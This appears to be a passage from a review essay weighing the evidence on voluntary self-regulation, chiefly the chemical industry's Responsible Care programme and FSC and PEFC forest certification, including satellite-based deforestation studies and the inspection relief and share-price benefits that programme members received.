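The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years as their pollution study. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. Their instrumental variable was regulators' pressure on firms over pollution, which they argued would affect the decision to join but not the number of accidents.

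Matching instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, which they still valued at $180 million a year in avoided losses. The larger figure could still be right if the firms that joined were more accident-prone in ways the records don't show, because matching would then miss much of the benefit. But the larger figure may also be too high because of the instrument. If a plant replaces leaking equipment to satisfy a pollution inspector and this prevents an explosion, the estimate would wrongly include that as an effect of Responsible Care.

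Some other figures also give reason to doubt the larger estimate. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report that membership prevented 5.75 accidents per 100 plants a year in a narrower category, accidents that involved dangerous processes or breaches of the programme's codes. Taken literally, this means that other accidents increased, because the fall in this category is larger than the fall in the total. A fall of 2.99 that equals 69.3% also implies a starting rate of about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year. Li and colleagues, who used the same accident categories for a later, overlapping period, counted only 150 accidents in 21,741 plant-years (one plant observed for one year), or about 0.7 per 100. Their sample was different, which may explain part of the gap, but the direction of the effect still seems more reliable than its size.

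The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the programme mainly helped its early members, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### Compulsory outside audits made no measurable difference

By 2002 Responsible Care required little that the law did not. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules then covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Some companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme. The association responded by requiring third-party certification, in which an outside body checks that a member meets the programme's standard.

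Some accounts date this reform to 2002, when the association approved the requirement in June, and others to 2005, when members had to start obtaining certification. The association began the certification process in 2004, and all members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007. Members must renew their certification every three years.

Auditors visit a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. They check that the company has a system for setting environmental and safety goals and measuring progress towards them, but the standard still sets no limit on a plant's emissions.

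Li and colleagues counted 32 accidents at members' plants in the ten years before 2005, or 3.2 a year, and 23 in the next six years, or 3.8 a year. The rate among non-members went from 5.9 to 6.0 a year. On these raw counts, the members' record got slightly worse relative to non-members'. The full analysis, which allowed for inspections, fines and lasting differences between plants, found no significant effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, reached the same conclusion with a sample of 1,136 plants.

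However, accidents were so rare that the audits could have helped without a detectable effect. Members' plants had no accidents in 2009 and five in 2010. The 2014 analysis estimated that certification led to 0.09 more accidents per 100 plants a year, with a margin of error from about 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more. Members had 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year over the whole period, so the data are compatible with certification having cut the rate in half.

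The published version of the pollution study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), also found no discernible effect. It followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and used several methods, including corrections for self-selection. Li and colleagues wrote in 2014 that certification reduced pollution, citing an early version of this research, but the final paper does not make that claim.

Both studies may understate the rule's effect, because members knew from 2002 that auditors were coming and some may have improved before 2005. The researchers also lacked membership records for 2002 to 2004 and had to infer who belonged in those years.

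### Whether firms cut only the harm they pay for

The studies of Responsible Care compare as follows.

| Harm | Study | Plants | Years | Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–1996 | Fixed effects | None significant |
| Pollution | Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | Instrumental variables | 15.9% higher for members |
| Accidents | Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | Instrumental variables | 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year for members |
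| Accidents | Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | Matching | 0.66 fewer per 100 plants a year for members |
| Accidents | Li and colleagues | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | Before and after certification | None significant |
| Pollution | Vidovic and colleagues | 821 | 1996–2010 | Before and after certification | None significant |

One explanation for the contrast between pollution and accidents in the years before 2002 is that firms reduce harm to themselves and neglect harm to others. An explosion injures a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and halts production, while fumes that drift over nearby streets may cost it nothing. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why outside audits did not improve safety, which is that companies already had their own reasons to follow the safety rules.

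Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because non-members also want to avoid explosions. The programme must have given its members something extra, which may have been shared know-how. A company that learns from another member how to prevent a fire will probably use the advice, but it has less reason to follow advice on emissions if doing so would cost money and benefit only the neighbours.

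The contrast could instead come from the methods. The pollution and accident studies share the same authors, period and industry, but they use different instruments, and the accident study's instrument is open to the objection about leaking equipment. However, matching doesn't depend on that instrument, and it also showed fewer accidents among members. The choice of method therefore affects the size of the benefit a good deal, but it probably doesn't explain the difference in direction.

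I think a more serious problem is the way the two harms enter the records.

Companies estimate and report their own emissions, but they would find it hard to leave out a death or several hospital admissions. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully. If joining the programme led a firm to do so, its recorded pollution would rise even if its actual pollution did not.

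The finding of no pollution benefit is better supported than the finding of fewer accidents, because researchers reached it with different methods and samples. The accident benefit rests on one study and does not appear in the later data. Self-interest remains a plausible explanation for a benefit in accidents but not pollution, but a proper test would apply one method to both harms at the same plants. It could also separate accidents that hurt only workers from those that released chemicals into the neighbourhood.

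### Programmes with more pressure from outside

Responsible Care had little outside enforcement, so its record may reflect that design more than the potential of voluntary programmes in general. King and Lenox contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American nuclear industry's own safety body. Joseph Rees, who studied nuclear safety after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO could turn to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice INPO passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

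The structure of the nuclear industry may deserve some of the credit, along with the regulator. The industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation had weakened competition among them, so members had less to gain from cutting corners. The evidence for INPO is an expert's judgement of a single case, because there is no good comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join such a programme at the same time, which makes its effect difficult to identify.

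ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires a plant to review its environmental practices, assign responsibilities and have a plan for correcting problems. The standard's sponsor strongly encourages certification by outside auditors, although a firm may declare its own compliance. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) puts the cost of setting up the system and having it audited at $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. The study compared about 3,700 American facilities and found that certified ones complied better with the Clean Air Act than they would have without certification, after allowing for past compliance and self-selection.

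The improvement was small. Later work by the same pair found that certified plants spent about one week less out of compliance than others, according to Coglianese and Nash's (2016) review of voluntary programmes, *Motivating Without Mandates*. Some studies found that certified plants cut emissions more than others did, but another found no such link. Responsible Care modelled its own certification on ISO 14001, which makes its disappointing results less surprising. Auditors in both programmes mainly examine how a company manages itself. Such audits may help a plant avoid breaking rules by mistake without changing how much it pollutes.

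The EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The EPA ended the programme in 1996 and declared that releases had fallen by half. Khanna and Damon, in a study that Coglianese and Nash review, credited the programme with a reduction of about 28% in its first three years.

Later researchers disputed how much of this the programme had caused. Vidovic and Khanna found that firms had made most of the reductions before it began. Firms could still count these because the programme used a 1988 baseline. Innes and Sam (2008), who describe this dispute, found real reductions, mainly in 1991 and 1992. Gamper-Rabindran found that the apparent benefit in the chemical industry disappeared when she left out two ozone-depleting chemicals. Companies had to phase those out anyway under the Montreal Protocol, an international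 treaty.

The threat of regulation also makes the effect of 33/50 harder to judge. Before launching the programme, the EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the chemicals on the list. Companies may have joined to make unavoidable cuts at their own pace and get public credit for them. Coglianese and Nash conclude from this and other cases that voluntary programmes work best when a law is likely to follow, and that even then their effects are usually small.

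Experience abroad gives some support to that conclusion. Mexican regulators tried voluntary agreements with leather tanneries because they lacked the means to enforce mandatory rules, and the same lack undermined the agreements. Chile, which had fairly strong environmental regulation, had more success with agreements that included targets, deadlines and penalties.

The total effect of a programme also depends on how many firms take part. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox" in which governments attach demanding entry conditions to the programmes with the best rewards, so few firms apply. The EPA's flagship programme, Performance Track, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Its selection was also imperfect. The agency's inspector general found that some members broke more rules and released more toxic chemicals than the average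 for their sector.

Inspections seem to affect whether firms keep their promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to carry out their commitments to regulate themselves when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Legal pressure can therefore help or hinder self-regulation, depending on its form. A firm that makes a promise under direct threat may do only enough to remove the threat.

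Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) had found a similar division in a programme that reduced penalties for companies that looked for their own violations and reported them to the EPA. Among plants that committed to do this, those with clean records had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the study found no evidence of improvement at plants with worse records.

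### What the records cannot show about catastrophes

A single disaster damaged the chemical industry's reputation, and counts of ordinary accidents and emissions are a poor way to measure the chance of another. Suppose each plant has a one-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe every year. Then 1,000 member plants have an 87% chance of operating for 14 years without one. If the programme halves the risk, that chance rises to 93%. A clean record would therefore be almost as likely under a useless programme as under one that halved the risk. Even without the programme, the 1,000 plants would have to operate for 1,000 years before researchers could expect ten catastrophes.

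Smaller accidents may help indicate the risk of large ones if they have the same causes, but the federal records mix different kinds. We can learn little about the risk of a gas leak from a worker's fall from a ladder, but perhaps quite a lot from a small fire caused by excess pressure. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's narrower category is more relevant to catastrophes, but their estimate for it is also the hardest to reconcile with the total. Routine emissions are even weaker evidence, because a plant can filter its chimneys without reducing the risk of a runaway chemical reaction.

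Responsible Care's code on emergency planning might save many lives if a plant exploded, but this benefit would not appear in records of emissions or accident numbers. The studies could therefore underestimate the programme's value.

Averages can also mislead in the other direction, because the risk of a catastrophe may be concentrated in a few badly run plants whose behaviour hardly affects an average over thousands. If those plants also have poor compliance records, Short and Toffel's results suggest that they are the least likely to do what they promised.

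## Satellite comparisons of certified and uncertified forests

Chemical companies report their own emissions, but satellites photograph forests whether or not the owners join a certification programme. The main forest programmes also ban clearing natural forest for other uses, whereas Responsible Care set no limit on emissions. Researchers can therefore use satellite images to check whether members comply with the ban.

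### How forest certification works

Governments failed to agree on a treaty against tropical deforestation at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. The next year, environmental groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) to see whether buyers could help protect forests instead. The council's members write its standard and vote in three chambers, which represent environmental, social and economic interests. The standard has ten principles on matters such as workers' rights, indigenous peoples' land and rare species, and national groups adapt the details to local conditions.

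The FSC leaves inspections to accredited independent certifiers. A certifier audits a forest before issuing a five-year certificate, then checks the forest again every year. If it finds a breach, it issues a corrective action request, which lists the changes the manager must make to get or keep the certificate. The manager also pays the audit fees, as *Community and Industrial Forest Concessions* (Bocci and Fortmann, 2023) points out. Because certifiers are paid by the businesses they judge, a strict one might lose clients.

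This division of labour can leave gaps. Earthsight, which investigates environmental crime, asked the FSC about a certified Brazilian logging company. A federal agency had suspended the company's concession (a right to log an area of public land) in 2023. The FSC replied that its rules did not separately require companies to report such a suspension, and that only the certifier could suspend a certificate.

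Certification gives the seller a label that can open markets where buyers insist on certified wood and may bring a higher price. Sawmills and traders need their own chain-of-custody certificate before they can pass the label on to shops.

European forestry associations set up a more flexible rival to the FSC in 1999, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* (Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues, 2025) compares the two schemes. PEFC's national bodies write their own standards, and PEFC endorses those that meet its benchmark. Many of its voting members have close ties to the industry. Both schemes forbid illegal logging and the conversion of natural forest and require outside audits, but the FSC has stricter rules on auditor independence.

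By 2019 PEFC covered about 320 million hectares and the FSC about 200 million, and some forests were certified under both. About 85% of certified forest is in Europe and North America, although the FSC was founded in response to tropical deforestation.

### How researchers use satellite images

Most of the studies below use a public dataset made from Landsat satellite images. It divides the world's land into 30-metre squares and records the year any square lost its tree cover.

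Self-selection is a problem here too. In Mexico, for example, certified forests were about six times as large as uncertified ones and farther from cities. Researchers therefore match each certified forest, or each square within it, with uncertified land with similar slope, rainfall, and distance from roads and towns. They then compare how tree loss changed in the two groups.

Suppose a remote forest lost 0.3% of its trees a year before certification and 0.2% a year afterwards. If similar uncertified forests went from 0.3% to 0.25% over the same years, certification probably prevented only 0.05 percentage points of loss a year. Comparing the certified forest with the average uncertified forest, which lost 1% a year, would make the effect seem much larger.

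Matching works best with many certified forests, and some tropical regions have only a few. Researchers can study a single certified forest by comparing it with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several uncertified forests. They choose the weights so that the average lost trees at the same rate as the certified forest in the years before certification. If a mixture of 60% forest A and 40% forest B closely tracked the certified forest's tree loss until its certification in 2008, the same mixture gives a reasonable estimate of the tree loss it would have had after 2008 without a certificate.

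The researcher then repeats the analysis on uncertified forests as a placebo test. If these forests often show gaps as large as the one in the certified forest, the original result is probably noise.

*Does Certification Change the Trajectory of Tree Cover in Working Forests* (2018) applied this method to three large FSC-certified forests, with data up to 2012. In Indonesia, tree loss was significantly lower than in the synthetic control in both years after certification. In Gabon, certification had no significant effect in any year. In the Brazilian Amazon, loss was lower in the first year after certification, higher in the next four and lower again in 2010 and 2012. The Brazilian pattern may reflect demand for timber. A certified company that sells more wood cuts more trees, and logging is hard to distinguish from clearing in satellite images.

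### Results from individual countries

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, studied 64 FSC-certified forests in Mexico from 2001 to 2012. They matched these with similar uncertified forests in the same regions and used fixed effects to remove permanent differences between forests. They found no detectable effect of certification on deforestation, either overall or when they looked separately at the north and the south, at forests that practised selective logging, and at each year before and after certification.

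Their best estimates pointed to slightly more clearing in certified forests, by 18–33% of the usual rate, but chance could easily have produced that difference. The usual rate was only about 0.1% of a forest's area a year, which makes any effect hard to measure. A rough calculation from their rounded figures suggests the data are also compatible with certification having cut forest loss by about a quarter.

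In Brazil the result was more favourable. Rana and Sills (2024), in *Inviting oversight*, used data from 2001 to 2019 to compare certified forests in the states of Pará and Rondônia with other forests that the authorities had designated for sustainable logging. After they corrected for self-selection, certified land was less likely to be deforested, although the result held better in some regions than in others. Logged forest in the Amazon is easier for farmers to reach and clear illegally, and Rana and Sills think that regular visits from auditors help protect it. FSC, which has an interest in the result, reports in a summary that the effect appeared on private properties and that the researchers matched plots by distance from roads, sawmills and cities.

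Researchers can compare three schemes in Chile's timber industry, where companies had been replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. Some companies joined the FSC, while the two largest at first preferred CERTFOR, a standard that the industry's trade association had developed with several quasi-governmental agencies. Meanwhile, the campaign group ForestEthics took out advertisements in the *New York Times* urging Americans to buy only FSC-certified Chilean timber. The retailer Home Depot helped arrange talks, and in 2003 the two companies signed up to the third scheme, the Joint Solutions Project, promising ten environmental groups that they would stop clearing natural forest on their land.

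Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, matched participating properties with non-participating ones and compared their conversion rates in 1986–2001 and 2001–2011. Together, the three schemes reduced conversion by 0.34 percentage points a year. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, this is a cut of 2% to 23%. The estimated reduction was 0.87 points on properties with only FSC certification and 0.51 points on those covered only by the Joint Solutions Project. CERTFOR alone had no significant effect.

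The combined result lost statistical significance when Heilmayr and Lambin allowed for properties of the same company behaving alike, but the separate results for the FSC and the Joint Solutions Project remained significant. They found no sign that companies had moved the clearing to neighbouring properties. All three schemes required companies to stop converting natural forest, so even a 23% reduction falls far short of full compliance, though the later period includes some years before the companies had joined. Heilmayr and Lambin estimate that the schemes saved about 3,800 hectares of natural forest, while owners of the properties they studied converted 124,000 hectares over the 25 years.

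Both the FSC and PEFC operate in Sweden, where researchers had better evidence than satellites could provide. Government inspectors there visit a random sample of private plots before and after felling. The researchers combined these records with a telephone survey that asked owners whether they were certified. They checked whether owners had spared sensitive habitats, left enough trees and high stumps standing, and set aside land for conservation. Neither scheme improved any of these outcomes, and Dröge and colleagues list the study among those that found no effect. The study covers only small private owners, because nearly all the large companies were certified and there was no group to compare them with.

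Guatemala gave concession holders little choice about whether to certify. When the government created the Maya Biosphere Reserve in 1990, it cancelled the existing logging contracts. It later offered new concessions to communities and companies on the condition that they obtain FSC certification within three years. Bocci and Fortmann compared land in these concessions from 2001 to 2017 with matched land in the same zone that had no formal management.

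The results depended on who ran the concession. Annual forest loss was 1.2 percentage points lower where the members, many with logging experience, lived outside the forest. It was 0.8 points lower in two communities that had lived from forest products since the 1920s, and 0.7 points lower in the two company concessions. It was 0.7 points higher in a concession run by recent migrants, most of whom had farming backgrounds.

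These figures probably overstate the programme's success, because Bocci and Fortmann left out three of the four concessions that the government had granted to recent migrants. The government later cancelled those three, which lost forest about twice as fast as the one that survived. An estimate of what happens when a government makes certification compulsory should include them.

The certificate itself may also have done little to reduce forest loss. Concessions began to follow a management plan before they were certified, so Bocci and Fortmann could compare the years just before certification with the years after it. Forest loss fell by only about 0.02 percentage points a year, and they had too few years of data from before certification to be confident of even that. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the plan and from giving someone exclusive rights to the timber. However, the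 managers wrote their plans knowing that they would soon need a certificate, so the requirement could have had an effect before certification.

Evidence from central Africa also suggests that management plans reduce deforestation. According to *Deforestation in the Congo Basin* (2020), deforestation between 2000 and 2010 was 74% lower in logging concessions with a forest management plan than in those without one. The effect took time to appear and was largest near communities and earlier clearings. One likely reason is that companies with a plan close their old logging roads, which makes it harder for illegal loggers, hunters and farmers to get in.

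Elsewhere the effects of certification have been small or mixed. Dröge and colleagues describe research that found a 0.1% reduction in forest loss in one of three regions of Peru and a 0.03% reduction in one of four regions of Cameroon. In Russia, certified and uncertified forests had similar amounts of large-scale clear-cutting. Blackman and colleagues cite other researchers who found that certification in Indonesian Borneo reduced deforestation but increased the number of small gaps in the forest.

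### Results for whole countries

Certification could also help uncertified forests, perhaps by changing national laws or industry practices, or it could push logging onto other land. Studies of whole countries would include both effects.

Dröge and colleagues examined up to 122 countries from 2005 to 2019. They found no sign that countries with more certified forest lost less forest, and no advantage for the FSC over PEFC. Certification was associated with very slightly more of the temporary loss that ordinary forestry causes. Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer (2026), in *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection*, found no link between either scheme and lower forest loss from 2013 to 2023. Poorer countries and those that produced more wood lost more forest to causes other than fire.

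Some earlier studies did find less deforestation in countries with more FSC certification. Dröge and colleagues attribute the difference to those studies' use of governments' own figures, which still count a clear-cut area as forest if the owner intends to replant it.

The effect of certification is hard to detect in national figures. Suppose the FSC certifies 5% of a country's forest and halves the loss there. If those forests would otherwise have lost trees at the average rate, the country's total loss falls by 2.5%. Global forest loss varied between 21 and 32 million hectares a year in the period that Taylor and colleagues studied, mainly because of fires and other causes unrelated to certification, so an effect of that size would be almost impossible to see. Taylor and colleagues accept that certification may have prevented larger losses. The national studies are better evidence that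 certification has not stopped deforestation on a large scale than that it fails in the forests it covers.

| Place | Study | Years | Method | Estimated effect on forest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Blackman and colleagues | 2001–2012 | Matching and fixed effects | None detectable |
| Two Brazilian states | Rana and Sills | 2001–2019 | Matched plots | Lower probability of loss, but less certain in some regions |
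| Chile | Heilmayr and Lambin | 1986–2011 | Matching, before and after | 2–23% less conversion for three schemes together |
| Guatemala | Bocci and Fortmann | 2001–2017 | Matched plots | From 1.2 points a year lower to 0.7 points higher |
| One forest each in Indonesia, Gabon and Brazil | *Does Certification Change the Trajectory of Tree Cover in Working Forests* | 2001–2012 | Synthetic control | Lower in Indonesia, none in Gabon, mixed in Brazil |
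| Up to 122 countries | Dröge and colleagues | 2005–2019 | National statistics | No reduction |
| Countries worldwide | Taylor and colleagues | 2013–2023 | National statistics | No reduction |

### Why certification worked in some places

Differences in strictness don't explain the schemes' results very well. The three Chilean schemes had roughly the same ban on clearing natural forest but got different results. Heilmayr and Lambin note that most of the early FSC members had helped to write the Chilean standard, whereas CERTFOR's drafters had left environmental groups out. They suspect that cooperation helped, but three schemes are too few to prove it. In Sweden the requirements of the FSC and PEFC were very similar, and neither had an effect.

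Enforcement may matter more than strict criteria. *Voluntary sustainability standards can mitigate deforestation-export trade-offs*, a study of palm oil, cocoa and coffee, found that standards with stronger enforcement were more effective, while stricter criteria alone did not explain the differences. This agrees with the finding from American factories that firms were more likely to keep their commitments when inspectors watched them closely.

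The effect of certification also depends on the pressure on the forest, partly because certification can't prevent more loss than would otherwise occur. The average forest in the Mexican study covered 3,645 hectares and lost 3.6 of them a year, or about 0.1%, so even a programme that halved the loss would have saved less than two hectares a year. Chilean companies were converting more than 2% of their natural forest every year, so there was much more to save.

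However, heavy pressure is not enough, because the Guatemalan concession run by recent migrants was among the most exposed and did worst. The difference may lie in who was cutting down the trees. In Chile, the companies that made the promise were doing the clearing themselves and could stop. In Guatemala, much of the threat came from cattle ranchers, some with links to drug trafficking, who had promised nothing. A certified community can keep them out only if it has guards, closed roads or help from the police.

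Researchers disagree about whether certification can make up for a weak government. Rana and Sills conclude from evidence in Brazil that it is most useful where governance is weak and deforestation pressure is high. Blackman and colleagues cite other researchers who concluded nearly the opposite from interviews with timber companies and landowners in Ecuador and Bolivia, that certification is unlikely to achieve much in a country that cannot govern its forests. In Mexico, where regulators lacked money and staff during the study period, certification had no visible effect.

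The remaining explanation is self-selection. Early promoters of the FSC in Mexico went to forests that were already well managed and had little to correct. An analysis of more than 1,000 corrective action requests to 35 Mexican forests found that most concerned minor procedural matters. This is not true everywhere. In a sample of 129 certified forests in 21 countries, most requests called for real changes on the ground.

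In Chile, campaigners targeted the largest companies. Properties that joined any of the three schemes had previously lost natural forest at 1.83% a year, more than twice the rate for central Chile as a whole. But FSC members had lower conversion rates than other plantation owners before they joined, and they still improved the most. It seems that a programme that attracts better firms can still change their behaviour.

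Chile had three advantages: the pressure was high, the members were causing the damage, and American customers were threatening to buy elsewhere. The evidence does not show which was decisive.

A newer study from Indonesia is a reason for caution about all the favourable results. The University of California, Santa Barbara, reported that deforestation fell just as much in supply chains without company pledges to end it as in those with them. Heilmayr, who worked on both this study and the Chilean one, said the companies that had made pledges "aren't unique". Anyone who looked only at those companies would have credited the pledges with the whole decline.

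### What tree cover misses

The public satellite data record loss of tree cover, whatever the cause. A careful logger who fells a few trees and lets the forest recover may therefore look worse than a neighbour who cuts nothing. The data also count plantations as tree cover, so replacing a natural forest with eucalyptus looks much like cutting and replanting it. Heilmayr and Lambin avoided this problem by using maps that distinguish natural forest from plantations.

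Forests can also deteriorate while still standing. Blackman and colleagues suggest that the FSC's main benefit in Mexico might be to prevent such damage, which their data could not detect. Some fieldwork supports this. A review cited by Dröge and colleagues found that certified forests and others using low-impact logging did better than conventionally logged ones on 76% of the environmental outcomes it covered, such as road density and the amount of living wood left.

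Satellite images cannot show hunting. Logging roads let hunters into remote forest, and the canopy can look intact long after most of the large animals have gone. FSC-certified companies in central Africa close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, give their workers other meat to buy and hire rangers.

Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, tested the result with cameras that photograph passing animals. They paired seven certified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven nearby uncertified ones and collected almost 1.3 million photographs of 55 species. The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions. The ratio was 2.7 for animals heavier than 100 kg and 2.5 for forest elephants. There was no difference for mammals under 10 kg, which are hunted less and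 breed faster. The researchers also found fewer signs of hunting in the certified concessions.

That pattern is consistent with certification reducing hunting, and it appeared in a region where tree cover had shown little effect, including no significant effect on tree loss in Gabon under the synthetic control. The paired sites had similar elevations and distances from roads, rivers and villages, so geography is an unlikely explanation. However, the study has no animal counts from before certification. Companies that already kept hunters out may have been more willing to seek a certificate, in which case the cameras recorded a difference that existed before certification. One certified company also refused the researchers access to its land.

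## Who gained from voluntary programmes, and whether rivals' costs rose

Firms paid to join these programmes even where the public benefit was small or hard to find, so they presumably expected to gain from membership. If only members gained, a programme could have put other firms at a disadvantage. Researchers have looked for these gains in share prices, inspection records and plywood prices.

### Responsible Care protected members and non-members alike

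Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), tracked the share prices of 735 American firms with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000. They searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks, and kept 92 accidents that injured or killed someone. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they estimated how a firm's shares would normally have moved with the market, then measured how far they departed from that estimate over five days. If a share was expected to rise by 1% but fell by 0.5%, the estimated effect is a loss of 1.5%.

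An average accident, which injured three or four employees, cost the firm responsible about 1.4% of its value. If an employee died, the firm lost a further 2.6%. Before Bhopal, an average accident also cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. That loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible once the programme existed.

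Firms did not need to belong to the programme to get this benefit, as members' shares did no better than non-members' after an accident at another company. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the chemical makers' trade association did about 0.8 percentage points more damage to other firms' shares than an accident at a non-member. That difference disappeared after 1989. Barnett and King compare members to neighbours who build fences to keep in their own trouble.

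That is nearly the reverse of a moat, which would make a firm worse off for staying out. Suppose an explosion at a member's plant would have taken 1.1% off the value of a competitor worth $1 billion. The programme saves that competitor $11 million whether or not it belongs. If membership costs $1 million a year, the competitor is better off by that amount each year it stays out.

Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion from ten years of chemical industry data. He asked whether firms might sustain such a programme for benefits that only participants receive, or to preserve a programme that helps everyone, and the evidence fitted a shared benefit. Nash likewise notes that firms outside a trade association still gain when the association's lobbying succeeds.

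It is puzzling, then, that any firm joined. Some may have joined partly because they had more to lose from other firms' accidents. When Barnett and King corrected for self-selection, they found that firms whose unrecorded characteristics made them likely to join also tended to lose more value when another firm had an accident. Such a firm might pay for the programme even though its competitors benefited for free.

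Large chemical companies may also have pressed their suppliers to join. Chemical makers buy a lot from one another, so a large member could make participation a condition of doing business. That would put non-members at a disadvantage, but the only evidence that this happened is a few anecdotes.

The 0.3% share-price estimate is much less certain than it looks, because only about 4% of the observations, probably a handful of accidents, come from before Bhopal. Barnett and King checked whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal, and found that the number of days since the disaster did not explain the results. But they could not rule out every other change around 1990 as an explanation.

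Barnett and King suspect that the programme worked by reassuring people. Members held thousands of plant tours and improved their emergency response, and the association spent millions on advertising. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears. But Barnett and King did not measure how much any member communicated. If they are right, the industry could have gained whether or not its plants became cleaner, which would fit the finding that members did not cut pollution faster than other firms.

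### Fewer inspections for participants

Governments can give participants benefits that other firms don't get. A firm might join a voluntary programme in the hope of fewer inspections, which take up managers' time and may lead to fines or a lawsuit. The EPA said its 33/50 programme offered no such reward. Participation was to be "enforcement neutral", with no relief for firms that joined and no special scrutiny for firms that didn't.

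Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found otherwise. They followed 319 manufacturing firms and their 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. By the end of that period, participation had lowered a plant's chance of being inspected in a given year by 26%, its number of inspections by 37%, and its chance of facing an enforcement action, such as a notice of violation or a lawsuit, by 44%. These estimates control for how much each firm had recently polluted, so the drop in inspections was not simply a result of participants becoming cleaner.

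The raw figures are less dramatic. The share of participants' plants inspected at least once in a year fell from 32% before the programme to 30% afterwards, while the share of other firms' plants rose from 25% to 28%. Inspectors still visited participants' plants more often, but the gap narrowed.

Firms that had recently faced an enforcement action were about 12 percentage points more likely to join, against an average participation rate of about half. Innes and Sam take this as evidence that the prospect of fewer inspections drew these firms in, since they had the most to gain from leniency.

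It is harder to say whether this raised costs for non-participants. An agency with a fixed number of inspectors can use the visits it spares participants to inspect other firms, which is consistent with the rise in inspections at those firms. But the later years fell mostly under a new administration that was increasing inspections anyway, so the figures cannot separate the two effects.

The reward was also easy to obtain. The EPA invited more than 10,000 firms over the life of the programme, and fewer than 1,300 accepted. To join, a firm had only to file an unenforceable plan for reducing its emissions. A competitor that wanted the same treatment could have joined too, so the participants' advantage over it would not have lasted.

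Innes and Sam also looked for signs that firms joined to bring about a stricter law that would burden their rivals. They expected this to appeal most to firms that did a lot of research and belonged to industries with few competitors. Firms that spent more on research were somewhat more likely to join, but the evidence was weak, and the number of competitors made no clear difference. Even a strong link with research spending could have had another explanation, because research also makes it cheaper to cut pollution.

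Workplace inspectors seem to have favoured Responsible Care members in a similar way. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) focused on planned inspections by the federal workplace-safety agency, because its other visits are responses to events at the plant, such as accidents. Members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Their overall chance of an inspection was no lower, since the other visits continued.

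Causation could run the other way, because a firm that expects many inspections has more reason to join. In an earlier version, *Does Voluntary Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2016), Li and Khanna used a statistical correction for this and still found fewer planned inspections among members.

The accident records give little support for inspecting Responsible Care members less and spending the time on other firms. That would be sensible if the programme made firms safer, but any early benefit does not appear in the later data. An agency that relaxes its inspections because of membership may therefore be rewarding firms for belonging to a programme that no longer protects anyone.

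Some programmes openly reward members with lighter regulation. Mexico's Clean Industry Program lets certified firms delay inspections and possible fines, according to Vidovic and Khanna (2011). The EPA's later Performance Track programme offered less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. Getting a permit faster could help a firm more than avoiding an inspection if it lets the firm open a plant before its competitors do. But Performance Track had few members, and the evidence reviewed here does not show that non-members lost business because of it.

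### How voluntary action affects support for a law

Avoiding a law altogether would be worth more to most firms than avoiding an inspector. The preemption model assumes that people who might campaign for a law will lose interest if firms improve on their own. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), using survey experiments on how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. Even relatively modest programmes reduced support for much stricter government rules in all three groups.

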